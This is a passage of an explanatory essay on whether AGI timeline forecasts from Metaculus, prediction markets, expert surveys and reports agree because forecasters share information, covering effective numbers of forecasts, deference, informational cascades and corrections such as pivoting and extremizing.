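# Whether AI timeline forecasts agree because forecasters read each other's reports

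## The forecasts, how far they agree, and how they could come to agree

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines spread probability over a range of years, and people who quote them usually give the median, the date that splits the probability in half. Forecasters most often predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though nearly every forecaster defines it differently.

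Journalists and policymakers often rely on several timelines at once. If a forecasting website, a survey of researchers and a team of modellers all give the same few years, that date looks better supported than if only one of them had given it. This inference is sound if the forecasters worked separately. It is much weaker if the website's users read the modellers' work, the modellers looked at the website, or everyone started from the same chart. The first step is to establish what the forecasts are and whether they agree.

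### Four kinds of source

Forecasting platforms collect probability forecasts from volunteers and score them against what happens. The best known is Metaculus, where about 1,900 people have forecast, without betting money, when the first general AI system will arrive.

Traders on prediction markets bet on their forecasts, with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and play money on Manifold. They buy contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents can be read, with care, as a 40% probability. In January 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), Kalshi's traders put the chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030 at 40%.

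In an expert survey, a chosen group answers the same set of questions. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers), about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy on geopolitical questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey over the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

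Finally, expert reports come from a named person or group and explain the reasoning behind their dates, often with a quantitative model. The AI Futures Project, whose members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates every quarter. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder" in 2028, as of the project's 2 April 2026 update.

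Any headline year from the AI Impacts survey depends partly on the analysts' choices. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and merge the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgement.

### How Metaculus forms its crowd forecast

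Metaculus counts its AGI question among its most cited. Its method of combining forecasts affects how easily a single report could move the result. On a question about a date, each forecaster uses sliders to draw a probability distribution over the possible dates. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N), and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. It combines the weighted forecasts into the Community Prediction, whose median is the headline date.

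The weights rise steeply toward the newest forecasts. Of 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 44 carry about 40% of the total weight, and the newest 60 carry half. This roughly matches the site's own rule of thumb that about √N people, or 44 in this case, have to forecast or update before the Community Prediction changes substantially. So the prediction can move by several years because a few dozen of the most active forecasters changed their minds in the same week, perhaps after reading the same thing. This weighting lets the prediction respond to news without waiting for people who have lost interest, but the number of forecasters printed beside the date overstates how many people caused its latest change.

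By default, the site also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its author reaffirms it. For a question meant to run for twenty years, that would be two years. Bots' forecasts do not count towards the figure.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, to keep the first few forecasts from biasing later ones. After that, anyone who has not hidden it in their settings can see it. Forecasters can also read the discussion, which runs to more than 1,300 comments across the two AGI questions. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* presents this openness as a strength, "a feedback loop where forecasters learn from each other". It may well be one, but it also means that almost everyone who forecasts AGI on the site today has been able to see other people's numbers first.

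### The current figures

The table gives the latest figure for each source. "Quartiles" are the dates by which the forecast reaches 25% and 75%.

| Source | Date of forecast | Who forecasts | What they forecast | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 26 October 2026 | about 1,800 users | One system that passes several tests easy for a college-educated person, among them a Turing test | median 3 September 2027; quartiles 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 |
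| Metaculus, first general AI | 26 October 2026 | about 1,900 users | One system that passes four harder tests, among them a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a robotics task | median 8 November 2030; quartiles 26 March 2028 and October 2036 |
| Kalshi, via TechBullion | January 2026 | traders | OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | 40% |
| Polymarket, via TechBullion | early 2026 | traders | AGI by 2027 | 9% |
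| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI outdoes human workers at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | panel of over 300 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | panel of 60 | As for the experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
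| AI Futures Project, via Lee | 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that can do an AI company's coding in place of people | 2028 |

The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The market prices are less reliable than the other figures because they come from TechBullion, a secondary source. TechBullion gives 2040 for the AI Impacts survey, but *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives 2047.

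In one odd-looking entry, Metaculus users put a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI on dates before 23 September 2026, a month before the reading was taken. Some users may not have updated their forecasts, or some may think that a system has already passed the tests and expect the site to settle the question with a past date.

### Whether the forecasts converge

There is some support for the idea that AI timelines are converging. Metaculus forecasters expect weakly general AI in 2027, and Kokotajlo expects an automated coder in 2028. On 8 October 2026, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, simply predicted "AGI 2027". All three dates fall within about two years.

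However, they are for three different events, so forecasters who give the same year are not agreeing with each other. An automated coder is a milestone on the way to AGI, and a system could reach it without being able to do most other office work. Weakly general AI is defined by a short list of tests. Benaich doesn't define what he is predicting, and Lee asks how anyone will be able to grade it in a year's time.

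LEAP does not fit this pattern. Its experts' median date is 2050, twenty years after the Metaculus median for general AI, and the interquartile ranges do not overlap. The Metaculus forecast reaches 75% in October 2036, while the LEAP forecast reaches 25% in 2039. The true gap is wider, because the LEAP dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the published quartiles. These estimates are rough, since the panelist with the median probability and the panelist with the median date may be different people.

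Timing explains some of the difference. LEAP's panel answered in April and May, and in June 2026 the Metaculus forecast for general AI was still February 2033, more than two years later than its October forecast. Even using the June forecast, the gap between Metaculus and LEAP was seventeen years.

A single median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In LEAP's early rounds, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The top quarter gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less. Two surveys could therefore report the same median year even if their respondents disagreed widely.

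### How much of the spread could come from definitions

To meet LEAP's definition, an AI system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists, so 2050 is a forecast of when the panel will agree, which may be later than when the system first exists. A footnote to the same publication describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so a reader who takes the date from one sentence and the definition from another could easily compare the wrong things.

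80,000 Hours calls the Metaculus question too strict because it requires robotic skill, where AI lags, and too lenient because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. A system might pass the tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Changes of definition alone can shift a date by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds to AI outdoing people at every *task* by 2047, but to the automation of every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. LEAP's experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but they expect AGI in 2050. The software milestone uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate.

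Differences between groups are often smaller when the definition is held fixed. LEAP's superforecasters expect AGI three years earlier than its experts do. In April 2026, Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* stood at 2036, while the median on the Metaculus question with the same title and criteria was 2033 around that time. Part of that gap may exist because Manifold reports an expected date, which is a mean, and a few forecasts far in the future pull a mean later than a median.

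Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because some forecasts differ widely even when the definition is the same. On the identically worded question about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median was 2037 and the superforecasters' was 2028. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus' definition of AGI gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2048. By December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. ChatGPT came out between those two forecasts, so the gap reflects both the later date and the different forecasters. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the users who answer Metaculus' AGI question are unusually interested in AI.

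Differences in definition could account for the entire twenty-year gap between the LEAP and Metaculus forecasts, given how much a change of wording shifted the AI researchers' forecasts. A clean test of whether they do would be to ask LEAP's experts the Metaculus question in the same week that Metaculus users answer it.

### What the price of a distant AGI contract measures

Market prices offer only limited help with these problems when an event is years away, because the risk of losing money then gives traders only a weak incentive to price it accurately. One reason is that a trader who buys a contract today ties up money until it pays. If the exchange pays no interest on the stake, a contract that pays one dollar in T years with probability p is worth about p/(1+r)^T, where r is the return on a safe investment. With r at 4% and T at four years, a trader who believes AGI has a 47% chance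 should pay no more than about 40 cents, so Kalshi's 40% could reflect a belief several points higher.

For unlikely events, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by a date a year away costs 9 cents, and a well-informed trader thinks the true chance is 5%. The trader can buy the opposite side for 91 cents and expect 95 cents back, a gain of 4.4% over the year. A safe investment at 4% does nearly as well without the risk, so the trader has little reason to act and the price stays at nearly twice the informed estimate.

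Prediction markets with few traders give noisier forecasts. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question had 23 traders, few enough that one determined person could shift the date. Another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76% with seven traders. It resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so its price partly reflects traders' guesses about one person's judgment.

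Real-money contracts that depend on a company's announcement have a related weakness. A company can claim AGI for publicity or keep quiet for legal reasons, and the contract settles on what the company says. AGI could also change what a dollar is worth by the time the contract pays. A trader who expects AGI to bring great abundance or catastrophe has little use for the winnings, and will bid less than the probability alone would justify.

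Market prices are poor evidence of agreement. A price close to the Metaculus forecast may come from traders who share the Metaculus forecasters' belief, traders who copied it, or two errors that happen to cancel.

### Five routes to agreement

Forecasts could have come to agree, or moved closer together, in at least five ways, and more than one can operate at a time.

The most obvious way for forecasts to come to agree is deference, which means adopting someone else's number, wholly or in part, because of who gave it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* (2026) is a clear case. It charts the dates given by named forecasters, says that "seeing the history of other people's updates is useful information", and treats that history as evidence about future updates. Deferring is reasonable, because someone with little knowledge of AI who moves towards a better-informed forecaster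 will usually become more accurate. But the two forecasts then rest on one forecaster's knowledge, and anyone who counts them as separate evidence counts that knowledge twice.

Forecasters can also come to agree without reading each other's reports, because they use the same evidence. On 8 May 2026, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, at 80% success, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who followed such measurements could have responded that day by forecasting an earlier date for AGI, without looking at another forecast. Even if each forecaster reasoned carefully and alone, a misleading measurement would push all their forecasts in the same direction.

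Forecasters can also agree because they interpret the evidence in the same way. LEAP's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and its superforecasters predicted 3.5. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, a doubling every seven months, the pace that METR first reported in 2025, also gives about 3.4 hours. The match shows how closely two groups can agree when the same simple rule is available to both, but it doesn't prove that the panelists used that rule, since some may have answered after METR's result of 8 May.

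The fourth route is that one person's view can enter two forecasts, which automatically creates some agreement between them. LEAP's policy experts include staff of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own analyses of AI trends, so the survey and those analyses are partly the work of the same people. Metaculus lets anyone open an account, including superforecasters and people who write expert reports.

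Question wording can also make forecasts agree, and it is the easiest cause to overlook. In 2025 LEAP asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" progress as the scenario closest to reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that the LEAP report then presented the answers as if they were probabilities of rapid progress. The Institute has since corrected the text. If one expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and another thinks it has a 60% chance, but both expect about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", both answer 25% and the results hide their deep disagreement. Copying another forecast's wording has a weaker effect. For example, using the Metaculus criteria in a market encourages traders to start from the Metaculus date.

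Loose labels can also create apparent agreement after the forecasts are made. TechBullion writes that the "median expert estimate" for AGI has fallen to 2033, the same year as the Metaculus median it then cites. Metaculus users are volunteers, and few of them may be experts. A reader who treats the "expert" 2033 and the Metaculus 2033 as separate forecasts that agree will be counting one source twice.

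### Why the final numbers do not reveal the route

Experts and superforecasters in LEAP did converge on one question. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, participants rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card, and level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's ratings barely changed.

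Deference could have produced these numbers, because the Institute published the first round's results between the rounds, and a superforecaster who trusted the experts could have moved most of the way towards their forecasts. Shared evidence could have had the same effect, since both groups saw the same nine months of new AI systems and the superforecasters, who started lower, had more room to raise their forecasts. Members of both groups could also have shared an assumption, such as that the same trend would continue to 2040. The scale itself may have contributed, because it had only a few, memorable options, and "technology of the century" was the most common choice in both groups in the second round.

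If the superforecasters moved because of the news, a superforecaster outside the survey who never saw the experts' figures would have moved about as far, whereas if they moved out of deference, that person would have stayed near 7.50. The averages would be the same either way, so they can't show which explanation is true, and how strongly the narrower gap counts as confirmation depends on that.

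## What agreement is worth when information is shared

Whether LEAP's superforecasters moved towards its experts out of deference or in response to the same news, the two groups now share more information and are more likely to be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right, and under simple assumptions we can calculate how much weaker.

### The effective number of forecasts

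Averaging forecasts helps because their errors can cancel. If one person's date for AGI is ten years too early and another's is ten years too late, the average is exactly right. If both are ten years too early, so is the average. The error correlation, r, measures how much two forecasters' errors tend to move together. It is 0 when one person's error gives no clue to the other's, and 1 when two equally accurate people make identical errors.

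Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate. Each person's error averages zero over many questions and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair has the same error correlation r. The error of the crowd's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n² products. Of these, n are one person's error squared, which average σ², and the other n(n − 1) are one person's error times another's, which average rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives

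variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler, who studied m in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), call such upper bounds "remarkably low". Even at r = 0.1, a crowd of 1,900 equally weighted forecasters, about as many as have answered Metaculus' AGI question, would be worth just under ten independent ones.

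Experts' judgements are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the errors of the thirteen people at *Time* had a correlation of 0.60, the group would be worth 1.6 independent forecasters. However, good forecasters' answers correlate even when their errors don't, because the answers all rise and fall with the true values, so a correlation between forecasts can't simply replace r in the formula.

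Consulting different evidence may not help much either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's forecast is a weighted average of several cues plus random error. If two experts have no random error and each relies on a single, different cue, their forecasts correlate as strongly as the two cues do. For example, one AI forecaster might follow only benchmark scores and another only AI companies' revenue. If the same investment boom pushes up both, they could still make the same mistake.

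Nobody can yet measure r for AGI forecasts, because their errors can't be calculated until AGI arrives. Researchers have measured r for AI models, which can answer thousands of questions with known answers. For human forecasts of AGI, r has to be estimated from assumptions about what the forecasters have read.

### A report and its nine readers

Suppose an expert report gives a date for AGI, with an error variance of 1. Nine people read it. Each also has a private estimate, based on evidence nobody else has, with an error variance of 4. All ten errors are independent with mean zero. If one unit is five years, the typical error (standard deviation) is five years for the report and ten years for each private estimate.

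A reader's forecast is most accurate when it weights each source by the inverse of its variance. The report then gets a weight of 0.8 and the private signal gets 0.2. The variance of the reader's forecast is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, down from 4 before the reader saw the report.

Reading the report made every forecaster much more accurate but made the crowd's average less accurate. When the nine forecasts are averaged, the private errors largely cancel and add only 0.2² × 4/9, or about 0.02, to the variance. The report's error is the same in all nine forecasts, so it adds 0.64 however many readers there are. The average therefore has a variance of 0.66, compared with 4/9, or 0.44, if nobody had read the report.

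The formula for the effective number gives the same answer. Any two readers share 0.64 of their variance of 0.8, so r is 0.64/0.8, or 0.8. The nine readers are therefore worth 9/7.4, or 1.2, independent readers. Dividing 0.8 by 1.2 gives the crowd's variance of 0.66, allowing for rounding.

| Forecast | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, before reading | 4 | 10 years |
| The report | 1 | 5 years |
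| Equal average of the report and the crowd that read it | 0.81 | 4.5 years |
| One reader, after reading | 0.80 | 4.5 years |
| Crowd of nine that read the report | 0.66 | 4.1 years |
| Crowd of nine that did not | 0.44 | 3.3 years |
| Best combination of the report and the nine private signals | 0.31 | 2.8 years |

The last row shows what the group could have achieved. An analyst who had the report and all nine private signals would give the report a weight of 0.31 and the average private signal 0.69, for a variance of 1/(1 + 9/4) = 0.31. The reading crowd has the same evidence, but its average forecast gives the report a weight of 0.8 because each reader sensibly chose that weight and averaging doesn't change it.

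An analyst who sees only the report and the crowd does worse by averaging the two than by using the crowd alone. Half of the average comes directly from the report and another 40% comes from it through the readers, so the report's total weight is 0.9 and the variance is 0.81. Double counting also makes people overconfident. Suppose a tenth person, with a private signal as good as the others', treats the report and the crowd as independent and weights all three sources accordingly. That person would calculate a variance of 0.36 for the combined forecast, but its true variance is 0.68.

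Most earlier definitions of crowd wisdom compare the crowd's accuracy with its average member's, according to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014). This comparison doesn't detect the harm from a shared report. The crowd that read the report passes, with an error of 0.66 against 0.80 for its average member, although it would have been more accurate without the report. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) likewise found, in experiments on the earnings-forecast site Estimize, that independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus.

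The report's effect also depends on the size of the crowd. With fewer than six readers, the report makes the crowd more accurate, because the errors in so few private signals don't cancel out well. With six it makes no difference, and with more than six it makes the crowd less accurate.

### What the gap between a report and a crowd measures

If nobody in the crowd has read the report, the typical gap between the two dates is the square root of 1 + 0.44, which is 1.2 units, or six years. After everyone has read it, the crowd's date is 80% report and 20% private signals, so the gap shrinks to a fifth of that, 0.24 units, or a little over a year. The report is no more accurate than before and the crowd is less accurate, but an observer might take the smaller gap as impressive confirmation.

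The small gap also makes a bad report harder to notice. Suppose the report's typical error is ten years, but its readers still believe it is five. The typical gap between the report and a crowd that hadn't read it would be ten and a half years rather than six, which might prompt someone to look for a mistake. The gap between the report and its own readers would be about two years rather than one, and that closeness mostly reflects how much weight the readers gave the report.

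The small remaining gap is still useful because it helps to estimate the readers' private signals. Suppose the report's date is 2030 and the crowd's is 2031. Someone who knew that readers give the report a weight of 0.8 could work out that their private signals average 2035, since 0.8 × 2030 + 0.2 × 2035 = 2031. The best combined date is then about mid-2033, later than both published dates, whereas averaging those two dates gives mid-2030. For real AI timelines, nobody knows the weights, and a one-year gap could equally come from a crowd that never read the report and happened to agree with it.

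### The case for deference

Expert reports are still worth reading, because they reduce a reader's typical error from ten years to four and a half. That is a large gain for anyone who has to make a decision, such as a student choosing a career or an official planning a budget. Someone with no private evidence should adopt the report's date, although their forecast then adds nothing to what the world knows about AGI.

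Deference can help even when the reader overrates the report. If the weights stay at 0.8 on the report and 0.2 on the reader's own signal, and the report's true variance is v, the reader's variance becomes 0.64v + 0.16. This is below the original 4 as long as v is below 6. So a reader who believes the report is four times as accurate as their own signal can gain by blending the two even if the report is actually somewhat less accurate, because the errors are independent and partly cancel.

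Deferring can make the crowd's average less accurate even when individual readers do no worse. If v is 6, each reader is as accurate as before reading, but the variance of the crowd's average is about 3.9 instead of 0.44, almost nine times as large. Individuals who check their own records would see no harm in having deferred.

Forecasters can avoid most of this conflict by recording two forecasts, one before they read the report and one after. They can act on the later forecast, and an analyst can combine the earlier ones with the report. This is difficult with AI timelines because someone who has followed the subject for years has no forecast from before they read anything. They can still record what they believe before reading the latest report, which at least separates that report's influence from other influences.

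### How a crowd can stop learning

In the example, everyone reads the same report, but nobody sees what the other readers conclude. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) showed that when people decide in sequence and see what those before them chose, sensible people can end up ignoring their own evidence. They called this an informational cascade.

In a simple version, the right answer is equally likely to be A or B. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

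1. The first person has only a private signal, so the choice reveals it. Say it is A.
2. The second person now knows of one signal for A. With a second A signal, they choose A. With a B signal, the evidence is balanced and they choose B. This choice also reveals the signal behind it. Say it is A again.
3. The third person knows of two signals for A. Even with a B signal of their own, A leads by two to one, so they choose A whatever their signal is.
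4. The fourth person sees three choices of A but realises that the third would have chosen A regardless. They still know of only two signals besides their own, so they choose A too, as does everyone after them.

A thousand people may all choose A because of two people's signals. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first, so a cascade begins as soon as a pair agrees. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the cascade settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16%. If 101 people had voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

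Cascades are also fragile, because people who understand how little evidence a cascade rests on will abandon it after a modest amount of contrary public news. A large crowd may therefore shift suddenly because the old consensus had little evidence behind it, rather than because the new evidence is strong.

AI timelines don't fit this model exactly, because a date usually reveals part of a forecaster's private signal, while a choice between A and B can hide it completely. The nine readers' forecasts still contain 20% of their private signals, which an analyst can recover. Rounding can remove that part, however. If the report's date is 2030 and readers round to the nearest five years, a reader whose private signal is 2042 should forecast 2032.4, which rounds to 2030. That reader's evidence is then lost, as the third person's was. Something similar may happen when people discuss whether AGI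 is "near" or repeat a single headline year.

### When agreement is rational

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start with the same prior and update correctly on different evidence, their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person gives an event before seeing any evidence. The new probabilities are common knowledge when each person knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

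Each person's number is evidence for the other. If Ann gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance and Bob gives it 40%, Ann learns that Bob has seen evidence that makes it less likely, and Bob learns that Ann has seen evidence that makes it more likely, so both should revise. If Ann only drops to 65% after hearing Bob's number, Bob learns that her evidence is strong relative to his, and he revises again. They can stop only when neither can learn anything more from the other's number.

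The nine readers could also each work out the other eight private signals if they saw one another's forecasts and knew the weights behind them. All nine would then arrive at the best combined date, with a variance of 0.31. Their error correlation and effective number of forecasts would both be 1, yet each forecast would be more accurate than any other in the table. A low effective number means that extra forecasts add little to the first one, which may still be accurate.

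Even perfectly rational people can agree without using all the evidence they have between them. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and state the probability that the two coins match. Both say 50%. Their estimates are common knowledge and neither has a reason to revise, but if they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the coins match. Forecasters who share their dates but not their reasons can be in the same position.

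AI forecasters don't satisfy Aumann's conditions. People who know one another's AI timelines have disagreed for years, so either they started from different priors or they doubt one another's reasoning. Many also use "AGI" to mean different events. When some of them do agree, we can't infer from the theorem that they got there by pooling what they know.

### Correcting the average with guesses about other people

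If a crowd's average gives too much weight to shared information, an analyst could try to correct the average afterwards. Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed a method for this called pivoting. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), they propose asking each person for their own best forecast and for a guess at the average forecast of everyone else. The average of the forecasts is f, and the average of the guesses is g.

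People can't see one another's private evidence, so they rely more on shared information when they guess what others will forecast. Their guesses (g) are therefore closer to the shared information than their own forecasts (f) are, and the difference f − g points from the shared information towards the private. The smallest correction, minimal pivoting, adds this difference to f once, giving 2f − g. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) adds it twice, giving 3f − 2g.

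In the example, the report's date is 2030, the private signals average 2035, and f is 2031. Each reader expects the others to have given the report a weight of 0.8 and uses his or her own forecast as the best guess at the others' private signals. So g is 0.8 × 2030 + 0.2 × 2031, or 2030.2. Minimal pivoting gives 2031.8 and neutral pivoting gives 2032.6, while the best possible date is about 2033.5. Over many such cases, neutral pivoting has a variance of 0.35, lower than the 0.66 of the crowd that read the report and the 0.44 of a crowd that never saw it.

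Rilling chose to add the difference twice because this is the largest correction that can't increase the error in a large crowd, whatever its members know. Let p be the share of people who have private information and w the weight they give it. In a large crowd the private errors cancel, and the simple average retains a fraction 1 − pw of the shared error. Adding the difference ψ times multiplies this fraction by 1 − ψpw. Since p and w both lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier stays between −1 and 1 when ψ = 2, so the error can't grow, but it could with a larger ψ.

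Rilling tested the method on twelve datasets, with crowds of 46 to 165 people estimating things such as calories, grocery prices and the bias of coins. Neutral pivoting had a lower error than the simple average on all twelve, and on eight it had the lowest error of the seven methods compared. The error fell by 30% in one coin experiment and by 9% for calories. It fell by only 3% and 1% on the two datasets most like AI forecasting, which were about the winners of college basketball games. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes recent improvements on the original pivoting method as mild.

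McCoy and Prelec (2017) apply a related idea to multiple-choice questions in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*. Suppose 80% of people would say yes to a question if the answer were yes, and 70% would say yes even if the answer were no. A 70% majority for yes is then evidence for no. For such cases, they and a colleague had earlier proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Applied to AI timelines, this rule would select "AGI by 2035" if more people held that view than forecasters thought would hold it.

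### Whether pivoting would work on AI timelines

Pivoting requires each person's own forecast and their guess about other people's forecasts, a pairing that AI forecasters rarely provide. Metaculus publishes dates without such guesses. LEAP came closer by asking how many panelists would choose "rapid" progress, but it didn't pair that question with each expert's own probability of rapid progress.

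Asking for the guesses now would not be enough, because anyone who can see Metaculus' Community Prediction already knows what the others think and would copy it as their guess. Then g equals f, the correction f − g is zero, and 3f − 2g is just f. The method would detect no shared information, even though everyone had seen the same number.

The theory also assumes that people's private signals are independent and right on average. AI forecasters' evidence probably overlaps in a more complicated way, with some sharing one set of reports and others another. Rilling's data include a case of this kind, in which the better-informed people all saw the same extra coin tosses. His guarantee doesn't cover this case, and neutral pivoting did no better there than minimal pivoting, although both beat the simple average. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) notes that most theoretical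 results assume either a specific information structure or a large number of forecasters. A handful of expert reports is too few to meet the assumption about numbers, and neutral pivoting did poorly in crowds of about five.

*The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast of Earnings* (Kim, Lim and Shaw, 2001) shows that stock analysts' average forecast gives too much weight to what all the analysts know. It recommends a correction that needs no guesses, which is to add a positive multiple of the average's latest change to the current average. This makes sense if the change comes from new private information, but an AI timeline may have moved because everyone read the same report. If the nine readers' average was 2035 before they read the report and 2031 afterwards, the rule would give a date before 2031, although the best date is around mid-2033.

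### Pushing averages towards extremes

When forecasters have different information, their average is underconfident. In an example from *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017), one doctor looks only at a patient's MRI scan, another looks only at a blood test, and each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor, but any average of 90% and 90% is 90%.

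Satopää proves that, if forecasters use their information accurately, an average that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts practically never uses all of that information. He also disputes part of the usual account of double counting, arguing that the simple average gives shared information the right weight but private information too little. The simple average can therefore work well when forecasters know much the same things. For the nine readers, his account and the usual one are equivalent, because the weights on the report and the private signals add up to one.

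The usual remedy is extremizing, or moving the average probability toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. How far to move it depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If the two doctors had looked at the same scan, the right answer would still be 90%. But if the patient had a 50% chance of being healthy before the tests, and the tests err independently, each doctor's evidence multiplies the odds by nine, giving combined odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%.

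Which way to move the combined forecast depends on where the forecasters started, and this is a serious problem for AI timelines. Suppose two people each give a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, based on entirely separate evidence. If both would have said 10% before seeing any evidence, each has found strong reasons to expect AGI soon, and together their evidence justifies 80%. If both would have said 60%, each has found reasons for doubt, and together their evidence justifies about 23%. The usual rule would move 40% downwards in both cases, because 0 is the nearer extreme.

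Doctors can start from a base rate because they know how many people with similar symptoms turn out to be healthy. Forecasters have no comparable record for the arrival of AGI, and they disagree about which past events to compare it with. Without an agreed starting point or an estimate of how much information two forecasts share, an analyst who sees that both give 40% can't tell whether to raise the figure, lower it or leave it alone.

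Metaculus could collect some of the missing information before it reveals the Community Prediction on a new question. It could ask forecasters for their starting probability, their current forecast, their guess at the average forecast and a list of the reports they had read. The lists would show roughly how much their reading overlapped, although people may not remember everything that influenced them.

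## Experiments that control what forecasters see

The nine readers and the weights they gave the report were made up. In an experiment, a researcher can control what each forecaster sees and then compare the forecasts with a known answer. No one knows when AGI will arrive, so the experiments use marked balls, trivia questions and company profits instead.

### Counting one ball ten times

*Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2002) reports an early experiment at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Palo Alto. Groups of 9 to 11 Stanford students tried to work out which of ten letters, A to J, was the "true" one. An urn held three balls with the true letter and one ball for each of the other nine letters. Each student privately saw two or three balls drawn from the urn, each put back before the next draw. Some or all of the students also saw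 one or two public draws. Each student then divided 100 tickets among the ten letters according to how likely each letter seemed.

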